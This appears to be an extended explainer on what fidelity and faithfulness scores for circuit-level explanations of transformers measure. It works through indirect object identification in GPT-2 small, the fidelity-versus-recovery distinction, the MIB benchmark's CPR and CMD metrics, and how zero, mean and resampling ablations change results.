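# What does a fidelity score for a reduced explanation of a neural network actually measure?

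## Circuits, interventions and how a fidelity score is produced

A fidelity score is a number, usually a percentage, for how well a simplified explanation of a neural network matches the network itself. Such scores come from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks by working out what their internal parts compute. They take one behaviour, propose that a small part of the network (or a simple algorithm) produces it, and then alter the network's internals to see how much of the behaviour remains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Explanations with fidelity scores are much more modest, and each typically covers one narrow task.

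### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which contains the neurons. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while the MLP block works on each position separately.

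Heads and MLP blocks all communicate through the same channel, the residual stream. Each one reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads within a layer act independently and that their outputs simply add up. The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier parts have written. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

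r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the output of the attention block and m the output of the MLP block. After the last layer the network converts the stream into one raw score for every possible next token. These raw scores are the logits, and a standard function (softmax) turns them into probabilities.

An activation is the numerical output of any internal part of the network on a given input. A component is a part that the researcher treats as a unit, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern of activation that a separately trained model has identified.

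Each component adds its output to the stream, so the output of a head in layer 2 is available to every component in every later layer. We can therefore draw the network as a graph with components as nodes and an edge from each component to all the later ones. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can test the network by replacing one term with another and letting the rest of the network run on the result.

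### What a reduced explanation can be

The simplest reduced explanation is a list of components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that much of the literature treats a circuit as a collection of components responsible for some behaviour, typically without claiming that it is the smallest such collection. The list can be short, as when Arora and colleagues got near-perfect scores on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject) with about 200 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters.

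A list of components doesn't specify how they work together. A circuit with its wiring includes the edges between components as well as the components themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, defines "circuit" this way. An explanation that specifies edges can be wrong in more ways. For example, if heads A and B are both in the circuit but the edge between them is not, then blocking A's output from reaching B along that edge should not change the behaviour.

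The most ambitious kind of explanation is an algorithm with labelled variables, which the researcher maps onto the network. For example, the variable "the name that occurs twice" might be mapped to the activations of certain heads. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives one formal account of this idea, in which the network's many variables are partitioned into groups that correspond to the variables of a simpler causal model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the correspondence as two maps. One translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and the other translates a change to one of those variables into a matching change inside the network. Such an explanation can identify exactly the right heads and still be wrong about what their activations represent.

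### The generic experiment

Suppose a researcher has a circuit and wants to know whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Running the circuit's heads alone is not practical, because later components take the sum of all earlier outputs as their input. The researcher runs the whole network instead, and overwrites the activations that lie outside the circuit, in its complement. The procedure goes roughly like this:

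1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it.
2. Run the full network on the prompts and record the outputs.
3. Choose which activations to replace and what to replace them with.
4. Run the network on the prompts again and overwrite those activations as they come up. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered values.
5. Measure the behaviour again, compare it with the intact run and convert the comparison into a percentage.

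Ablation overwrites an activation to remove the information it carried about the current input. The replacement can be zeros, an average over a dataset or the activation from another input, and the choice affects the score. Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, so ablation with another input's activation is also patching.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model processes the landmark, a researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted run) and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt (the clean run), overwriting the output of one MLP block with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that block carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The patch can only reveal components that respond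 to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a location, so a component that tracks either of those features gives the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. A corrupted prompt in Italian would reveal the components that track language.

The usual measure in circuit work is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of d means the correct answer is e^d times as probable as the wrong one. At zero the two are equally likely, and below zero the wrong answer is more likely.

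A logit difference means little by itself, since some tasks and models produce large ones and others small ones. Researchers therefore put it on a scale:

score = (circuit − baseline) / (full network − baseline)

Each term is the logit difference averaged over the prompts. In the simplest version the baseline is zero, so the score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full network's. If the circuit has a logit difference of 3 and the full network has 4, the circuit scores 75%. Mueller and colleagues instead set the baseline to the logit difference of the network with every component ablated. The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. For example, a circuit scores above 100% if it favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does.

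### Faithfulness and fidelity

Researchers call this number "faithfulness" or "fidelity", but they also use both words for other numbers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took a faithful explanation to be one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They found no consistent formal definition of this property and many other names for it, including accountability, descriptive accuracy, transparency and fidelity. They reported that when the explanation is itself a model that can make predictions, fidelity means how accurately it mimics the original model's decisions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) apply this usage to circuits, measuring faithfulness by how similar the ablated network's output is to the full network's.

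Researchers still define faithfulness in different ways. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), it is a check that the components missing from an explanation have no influence on it. Mueller and colleagues complain that circuit researchers often define the term ad hoc, and Asiaee separates scores for how well a reduced model matches the original from scores for how much selected components contribute. The choice of definition can affect which explanation is judged better. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that, for explanations that highlight the important parts of an input, three published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their result does not cover circuits, but circuit scores involve similar choices about what to remove and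 how to compare.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. Nearly every explanation would therefore fail a yes-or-no standard, and they called strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They wanted criteria for when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. This is a good reason to report a score instead of a pass or fail, though it does not favour any particular score. The degrees they had in mind were finer than one overall percentage, since a method might be faithful enough for one task but not another, or only in some regions of the input space.

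### The reference case: indirect object identification

The best-known score of this kind is for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple algorithm solves it by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains.

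GPT-2 small does this well. On 100,000 prompts generated from 15 sentence templates, its average logit difference between the indirect object and the subject was 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the responsible heads. They used path patching, in which the altered activation reaches the rest of the network only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

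| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, through the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
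| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but push their logits down |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

The algorithm does not account for the last two groups of heads. Patching either of the Negative Name Mover Heads raised the logit difference, so these heads normally work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge and avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The researchers found the backup heads by ablating all three Name Mover Heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their outputs and made up most of the loss. This complicates any ablation test, since removing a component also alters the behaviour of the components that remain. It also makes the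 boundary of the circuit somewhat arbitrary. The circuit includes eight backup heads because eight heads outside the other groups had an effect above a 2% threshold, and only four of those closely resemble ordinary Name Mover Heads.

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. They specified the circuit by token position as well as by head, and it contains just 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. The full network's average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, or 87% of the full network's.

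The ablation applied only to attention heads, and all the MLP blocks ran as normal. In a separate test, GPT-2 small could not do the task at all when every MLP block after the first was ablated. The 87% is thus the performance of 26 heads together with all the MLP blocks, whose role Wang and colleagues left for future work. The figure also depends on whether performance is measured in logit difference or odds. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and a difference of 3.10 makes it about 22 times as probable, so a circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference keeps only about 63% of the odds.

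GPT-2 small is tiny next to current models, and the IOI result now serves mainly as a historical reference case, but researchers still use it constantly. Miller and colleagues call it the most studied circuit in any language model, and they got quite different scores for it when they varied the test. Mueller and colleagues included the task in their benchmark. In November 2026, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan used the circuit in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* to check whether the measured effect of a Name Mover Head stays the same after a change to an S-Inhibition Head that feeds it.

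The 87% is 3.10 divided by 3.56. The 3.56 comes from GPT-2 small as it normally runs, but the 3.10 comes from a network in which averages replace most of the heads' outputs. Does the 87% measure how much of GPT-2 small's normal way of doing the task the 26 heads account for, or the effect those heads can produce in the altered network?

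## Two readings: a faithful reduced model or influential components

Asiaee distinguishes two kinds of claim that a score like the IOI circuit's 87% might support, and gives a formula for each. The first, abstraction or reduction fidelity, is that a simpler object preserves the network's causal behaviour. The second, a component-effect claim, is that chosen parts of the network causally support a behaviour.

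### The two formulas

To test a fidelity claim, a researcher needs two things to run: the original network and the explanation, which might be a hand-written algorithm, a compressed network or a circuit that stands in for the whole. The researcher gives both the same input, changes something inside the explanation, makes the corresponding change inside the network and compares the outputs. Asiaee defines fidelity as

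F = 1 − E[Z]

where Z is the discrepancy between the two outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and E[Z] is its average over the inputs and the internal changes. In the simplest version, Z is 0 when the two outputs are the same and 1 when they differ, so F is the share of tests in which they agree. F is an agreement score, meaning that it compares the explanation with the network input by input. The internal changes are part of the test because two systems can give the same outputs on ordinary inputs and compute them in different ways.

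A component-effect claim involves only the network. The researcher runs it on a clean prompt, then on a corrupted one, then on the corrupted prompt again with the chosen components' activations copied in from the clean run. The result is a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures the behaviour, for example as a logit difference. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the components recover 75% of the gap. Asiaee clips each result to between 0 and 1, then averages over prompts.

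The formulas differ in what counts as a perfect result. F is highest when the explanation matches the network, so favouring the right answer too strongly lowers the score as much as favouring it too weakly. Recovery rises with the strength of the behaviour, at least until the cut-off, so a set of components that produces more of the behaviour than the intact network still gets the maximum score.

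Asiaee's fidelity class includes pruned and compressed networks, and high-level algorithms that researchers test by swapping internal values between inputs. The component-effect class includes activation patching, path patching and causal tracing, a kind of patching that restores activations one place at a time to find where they matter. Circuits appear in both classes, since Asiaee lists them among the simpler objects that might preserve the network's behaviour and lists "circuit ablation" among the component-effect methods.

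Asiaee acknowledges that some cases are unclear, and in the main text puts two tests near the boundary. One is causal scrubbing, in which researchers resample every activation in all the ways that should make no difference if their hypothesis is right. The other is circuit completeness, the degree to which the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the circuit. But an appendix table lists causal scrubbing under fidelity and gives circuit faithfulness as the boundary case, since a circuit can be "a reduced mechanism for the behavior" or "a component set with high causal effect". Asiaee thinks that which claim a test bears on depends on the reported score.

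By that standard, the usual circuit score is closer to recovery than to fidelity. It has the same form as the recovery formula, with an ablated run in place of the corrupted one. Asiaee also used recovery to score circuits for the IOI task. But researchers call the usual score "faithfulness", so readers can easily mistake it for F.

### An example with three heads

Suppose three attention heads produce the whole logit difference on some prompt, and their contributions add up. Head 1 contributes +4, head 2 contributes +2 and head 3 contributes −2, for a total of 4. An ablated head contributes nothing, so the baseline is zero. On a second prompt, head 1 still contributes +4, but head 2 contributes +3 and head 3 contributes −1, for a total of 6.

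| Heads kept | Logit difference, prompt 1 | Score | Logit difference, prompt 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 67% |
| Heads 1 and 2 | 6 | 150% | 7 | 117% |
| Heads 1 and 3 | 2 | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| All three | 4 | 100% | 6 | 100% |

On the first prompt, head 1 gets a perfect score by itself, even though each of the other two heads shifts the logit difference by 2, half of the network's total. Those two shifts happen to cancel on the first prompt but not on the second, where head 1 falls a third short.

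On both prompts, head 1 adds 4 to the logit difference, the largest effect of the three heads, while head 2 pushes towards the right answer and head 3 pushes against it. But head 1 alone gives the same output as the network only on the first prompt. Heads 1 and 2 together don't give the same output as the network on either prompt, even though this pair has the highest fidelity score each time.

A change inside the network can also expose the difference. If we ablate head 1 on the second prompt, the network still has a logit difference of 2, but an explanation consisting of head 1 alone has a logit difference of zero. The same ablation reveals no problem on the first prompt, because heads 2 and 3 cancel and both logit differences are zero. Ablating head 2 would reveal the problem there, but in Asiaee's scheme each change starts from a variable in the explanation, and this explanation doesn't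 include head 2.

The two formulas rank these circuits in opposite orders. Here the discrepancy Z is the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the network's, as a share of the network's. Averaged over the two prompts, head 1 has a fidelity of 83% and the pair has 67%. With recovery capped at 100%, head 1 still has 83%, but the pair has 100%. Head 1's score stays the same because it never overshoots. When a circuit's logit difference lies between zero and the network's, the share it recovers and the share it misses add up to one, so both formulas give the same score with this discrepancy. The scores can differ when a circuit leaves out components that push against the answer, because it can then overshoot.

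*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits of neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01. A circuit could score above 1 when the neurons outside it suppressed the answer on balance. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the network's prediction, but the network did not depend on that circuit very much. Ablating it left much of the answer's probability intact because other pathways supported the same word.

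Dropping the two Negative Name Mover Heads from the IOI circuit would probably raise its score above 87%, since they reduce GPT-2's preference for the right answer. That would look like an improvement to someone who wants the heads that produce the right answer, but someone who wants a small model of GPT-2 would lose part of what GPT-2 does.

### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues found that the literature used "faithfulness" for both aims. Some researchers measured whether a circuit improves task performance. Others, including Wang and colleagues in their work on the IOI circuit, wanted to capture every component with a measurable effect, whether it helps or hurts. Many studies mixed the two, for example by searching for both helpful and harmful components and then scoring the circuit on performance. Mueller and colleagues considered both aims valid, so MIB has two scores, the integrated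 circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD).

Both are scores for a method of finding circuits, and they cover circuits of many sizes. The method first gives every edge or component in the network an importance score. The evaluator then builds a series of circuits from the top-scoring ones, at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. For each circuit the evaluator computes the usual score as a fraction f, which is 0 for the fully ablated network and 1 for the intact one. Plotting f against circuit size gives a curve. CPR is the area under it, and CMD is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1:

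CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the proportion of edges in the circuit, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Using the whole curve avoids choosing a cut-off for which components count as important. It also favours methods that get good results from small circuits.

Two invented curves show how the scores can disagree. Each curve has four sizes of equal width, so its area is the average of four numbers.

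| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.975 | 0.175 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

A wins on CPR and B wins on CMD. A reaches 1.0 sooner, which helps it on both scores, but its third circuit overshoots by 0.3. The overshoot raises A's CPR and counts against its CMD. In general,

CMD = 1 − CPR + 2 × (the area of the curve above 1)

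so for any one series of circuits the two scores carry the same information unless some of the circuits overshoot. B never overshoots, and its scores add up to exactly 1.

CMD is closer than CPR to the fidelity reading, but it is still not F. The fraction f compares average logit differences, so a circuit that favors the correct answer too strongly on half of the prompts and too weakly on the rest can have a perfect CMD. CMD also doesn't involve making corresponding changes inside the explanation and the network. A low CMD shows that, on average, the circuits favor the correct answer about as strongly as the network does.

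### How methods rank

Mueller and colleagues compared several methods, most of which use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each activation. This takes much less compute than replacing them one at a time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for edges. Its two EAP-IG variants make the estimate more accurate by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and replacement activations. NAP-IG does the same for individual neurons. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) instead trains a mask over the edges so that the masked network's output stays close to the full network's.

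The selected results cover IOI in GPT-2 small and simple multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B. UGS needed too much memory for the larger model.

| Method | IOI: CPR | IOI: CMD | Multiple choice: CPR | Multiple choice: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
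| NAP-IG | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 | – | – |

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores across all the tasks and models. EAP-IG-activations and UGS came close to it on CMD but fell behind on CPR. Mueller and colleagues found this unsurprising for UGS, because its training rewards preserving the network's behaviour rather than finding only the helpful components. The table's largest divergence between the two scores is for NAP-IG, which on the multiple-choice questions had the best CPR of any method but a CMD more than three times that of EAP.

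The two scores for a method usually come from different circuits. EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.85, which means that f averages 1.85 over the curve. On those same circuits its CMD would have to be at least 0.85, which is worse than random, yet its reported CMD is 0.03. The scores differ this way because Mueller and colleagues built the circuits for each metric differently. For CPR they took the components with the highest importance scores, which are the ones that help most. For CMD they ignored the sign and took the components with the largest scores in either direction. So if a method leads on both metrics, its importance scores can produce two good sets of circuits, one for each purpose, but not necessarily one set that is best for both. UGS is an exception because its importance scores are probabilities and cannot be negative, so both rules select the same circuits. Its two scores for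 IOI add up to 1, as they should when circuits do not overshoot.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small transformer that they had trained to do IOI with a known circuit. Because they knew the circuit, they could measure how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG-activations did best with 0.81, and EAP-IG-inputs got 0.71. Exact edge patching, which replaces each edge's activation and measures the effect directly, got only 0.28, even though it had the best CPR and CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small. This is a single artificial model, and they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but the result is a reason not to treat a lead on either score as evidence that a method finds the right edges.

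A shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop invited other teams to submit methods to the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported different leaders on the two scores. Hybrid-Ens, from a team led by Mondorf, was strongest on CPR. It averages the edge scores of four existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. They noticed that the same edge can help on some samples of a task and hurt on others, so they filtered out edges whose sign was unstable. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful edges and filled the rest with the largest edges of either sign.

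Hybrid-Ens beat Nikankin and colleagues on CPR in all three combinations of task and model that both teams entered, by 2.43 to 1.89 on IOI in GPT-2 small and by smaller margins on the other two. The results were much closer on CMD, where lower is better. Nikankin and colleagues led by 0.01 on two combinations and lost the third, scoring 0.08 to Hybrid-Ens's 0.04. Most of the good methods already score near zero on CMD, so it does little to separate them on these tasks.

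A more recent comparison shows a much larger reversal. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method called MAttr and compared it with others on MIB by average CPR. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) then scored the released MAttr circuits against those from its own method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of task and model. MAttr had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from overshoot. Summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which puts their average CMDs at about 0.24 and 0.92. The random circuits of Mueller and colleagues did better than 0.92.

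This is not a reason to dismiss MAttr, because its average faithfulness curve also rose earlier than JuntaLearner's. CPR and CMD both give this early rise little weight because they measure circuit size on a linear scale. Circuits with more than 50% of the network take up half of that scale, while circuits with less than 5%, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, take up only a twentieth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while a second recovered nothing until the circuit had about 1% of the components, and then overshot. Both metrics scored the second ranking better, by 1.01 to 0.94 on CPR and by 0.05 to 0.06 on CMD, where lower is better. They proposed a third summary, the circuit recognition score, which puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale and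 caps f at 1. The first ranking scored better on it, by 0.76 to 0.59. Because of the cap, a circuit that greatly exceeds the network gets the same credit as one that matches it.

### The dispute over negative components

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object to CMD itself. Their method, GIM, modifies backpropagation to account for components that compensate for each other. On MIB, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, but both scored 0.07 on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, and that this improves only CPR because the circuits for CMD are chosen without regard to the sign of a component's score.

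Edin and colleagues also argue that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying a component with a strong negative effect. Such a component goes into the circuit early and lowers the logit difference, so f falls and its distance from 1 grows. They call the metric flawed for this reason and report their CMD results only in an appendix.

For example, suppose that seven heads contribute +1 each to the logit difference and an eighth contributes −3, for a total of 4. A method that estimates every effect correctly and ranks heads by absolute size puts the −3 head first. Its first circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, and its circuits match the network's logit difference only when all eight heads are included. With eight equal steps, its CMD is 0.875. A method that wrongly ranks the −3 head last gets a better (lower) CMD of 0.375, even though that head is the most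 influential in the network.

The effect is sometimes more balanced. In the three-head example, heads 1 and 3 score 50% and heads 1 and 2 score 150%. Both are 0.5 away from 1, so CMD penalizes leaving out the negative head as much as adding it too soon. Any penalty GIM received on MIB for finding negative components was too small to put it behind EAP-IG-inputs on average.

Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm a network uses, including when the behaviour is undesirable, which offers a partial reply. If a network contains heads that weaken its preference for its answer, an account without them describes a more confident network than the real one. GIM's CPR of 2.13 means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, favour the right answer about twice as strongly as the intact network does. That is a good result for a list of components that promote the answer,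 but it makes the circuits poor models of the network. A circuit consisting of a single −3 head is also a poor model of a network that gets the answer right, so its poor CMD score is appropriate.

The reply does not address Mueller and colleagues' other description of CMD, as a score for methods that locate components with any strong effect, including negative ones. That is a component-effect claim, and on it Edin and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a method that ranks components correctly can still score worse than another method. A direct test would compare each component's estimated effect with its measured effect, without requiring the components chosen so far to reproduce the whole network's behaviour.

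## What replaces the removed activations

Wang and colleagues got the IOI circuit's 87% score by replacing the removed activations with averages. The score would probably have been different with zeros, random noise or the outputs from a single other sentence. Researchers still disagree about which replacement to use. Arora and colleagues use averages, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses activations from other inputs, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros and then repeats the main experiments with averages.

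### Five kinds of replacement

The last column of this table gives the claim that each replacement tests when a researcher applies it to a component outside the circuit.

| Replacement | What goes | What stays | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component contributes | Nothing | The network can do without the component altogether |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the dataset | Whatever all the inputs in the dataset share | The component's variation between inputs doesn't matter |
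| Added noise | Fine detail, and more of it as the noise grows | A blurred version of the original | The exact value doesn't matter |
| Resampling | Information specific to the current input | Shared information and normal variation, along with information about another input | Any value the component normally takes would do as well |
| Optimal | Information about the current input | A constant chosen to do the least damage | The network can manage without what the component says about the input |

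Zero is a simple replacement value, but not a neutral one. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, later layers are tuned to values near 5, and zero is far outside the range they received in training, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model". Scores under zero ablation can also be hard to interpret. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to low-resource languages, scored sets of heads by the accuracy that remained when all other heads were replaced with zeros. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" scored higher than the circuit on several languages, even though ablating that set did much less damage than ablating the circuit. A high score under zero ablation can therefore reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that were interfering with the task.

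The effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over text built from templates, which kept grammatical information that an average over general text would have mostly lost.

Researchers usually add noise to the token vectors at the start of the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation, because the noisy value still depends on the original input. A total ablation uses a replacement that is independent of the input, such as zero, the mean or a randomly resampled value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, worry that noise pushes the network into states that did not occur in training, but suggest it as an alternative when there is no suitable way to swap one token for another.

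In resampling, the other input can be a random draw from the dataset or a chosen counterpart of the current prompt. Mueller and colleagues give each prompt in MIB a fixed counterpart, which they call a counterfactual input. One argument for resampling is that every component takes a value it would have on some input. But the choice of counterpart largely determines the task. If the counterpart of an IOI prompt replaces one of the original names with a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object.

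The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested methods for finding the backup heads in the IOI circuit, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with random values of matching mean and spread, and 0.75 with means. A method designed to detect backups scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. Ablating heads one at a time was a larger problem than the choice of replacement, because it misses components that matter only when others fail.

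### How the replacement defines the task

To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 has to predict that a name comes next and then pick the right one. Mean ablation replaces activations with their averages over similar sentences. These averages preserve the information that a name comes next, so a circuit can score well without the components that compute it. Zero ablation removes that information. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the step of predicting a name, and mean ablation to those who take that step as given.

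They demonstrated the point on a tiny transformer called X-Proportion. Its weights were compiled from a short program, so the algorithm is known exactly. At each position the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

One edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the only information the head uses from it is each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, the output doesn't change, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the model fails and the edge has to be included.

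Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and graded three automatic discovery methods against it. The methods relied on resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods so that all three worked on edges, then graded them against the resampling circuit. All three recovered it perfectly. X-Proportion is far simpler than a trained language model, but the result shows that a method can look flawed because it is graded against a circuit derived from a different type of ablation.

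The replacement also affects what counts as total failure. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced the activations of all the model's components with means, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing, because the means didn't indicate any particular sport. With resampling, its accuracy was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport and so led the model to a wrong answer.

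### Objections to zero and mean ablation

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) uses resampling and rejects both zero and mean ablation, for three reasons given in its appendix.

Both methods can put the network in a state that no input would produce. Suppose a component's activations form a ring when plotted in two dimensions. Their mean is in the middle of the ring, where no real activation lies. Training never shaped the network's behaviour there, so the ablated network could do better or worse than it should.

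A second objection to mean ablation is that the measured effect can depend on irrelevant features of the data. Chan and colleagues imagine a network that predicts a number and gives larger answers when one module, irrelevant to the data under study, is set to its mean. Mean ablation then worsens the network's answers on those data if they were generally too high, which makes the module look useful, and improves them if they were generally too low, which makes it look harmful. Chan and colleagues argue that random resampling avoids both errors.

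The remaining objection to replacing activations with a constant is that it removes variation the network may rely on. Their example is a network with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Suppose a researcher tests the false claim that M2 is irrelevant by setting M2 to zero, which is also its mean. The network switches to M3, performance barely falls, and the claim passes the test. Resampling instead gives M2 a value from a different input. The network keeps using M2, so performance drops and the claim fails.

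This is a strong argument against using a constant to find out what the network normally does. The argument about unnatural states is weaker, because resampling can create them too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved this for patches that replace some coordinates of an activation and leave the others alone. Suppose all the natural activations lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. One has a first coordinate of r, the maximum, and another has a second coordinate of r. Combining those two coordinates gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle, although each coordinate has a natural value. The same thing can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. A circuit test also combines activations from different inputs, one for the circuit and another for the rest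 of the network.

### A defence of mean ablation: weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reply to all three objections. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

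The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The algorithm fixed all other nodes (individual neurons and channels) at their mean activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. When the researchers instead ablated the circuits and left everything else intact, performance on the tasks collapsed.

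The researchers also used replacements to test specific claims. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, the third attention layer seemed only to amplify a signal from the second. When they replaced the third layer's contribution with a linear function of the second's, the loss on the training data rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they replaced it with zero. This is better evidence that the third layer is redundant than zero ablation alone could provide, because the replacement is the value the layer would contribute if it only amplified the second layer's signal.

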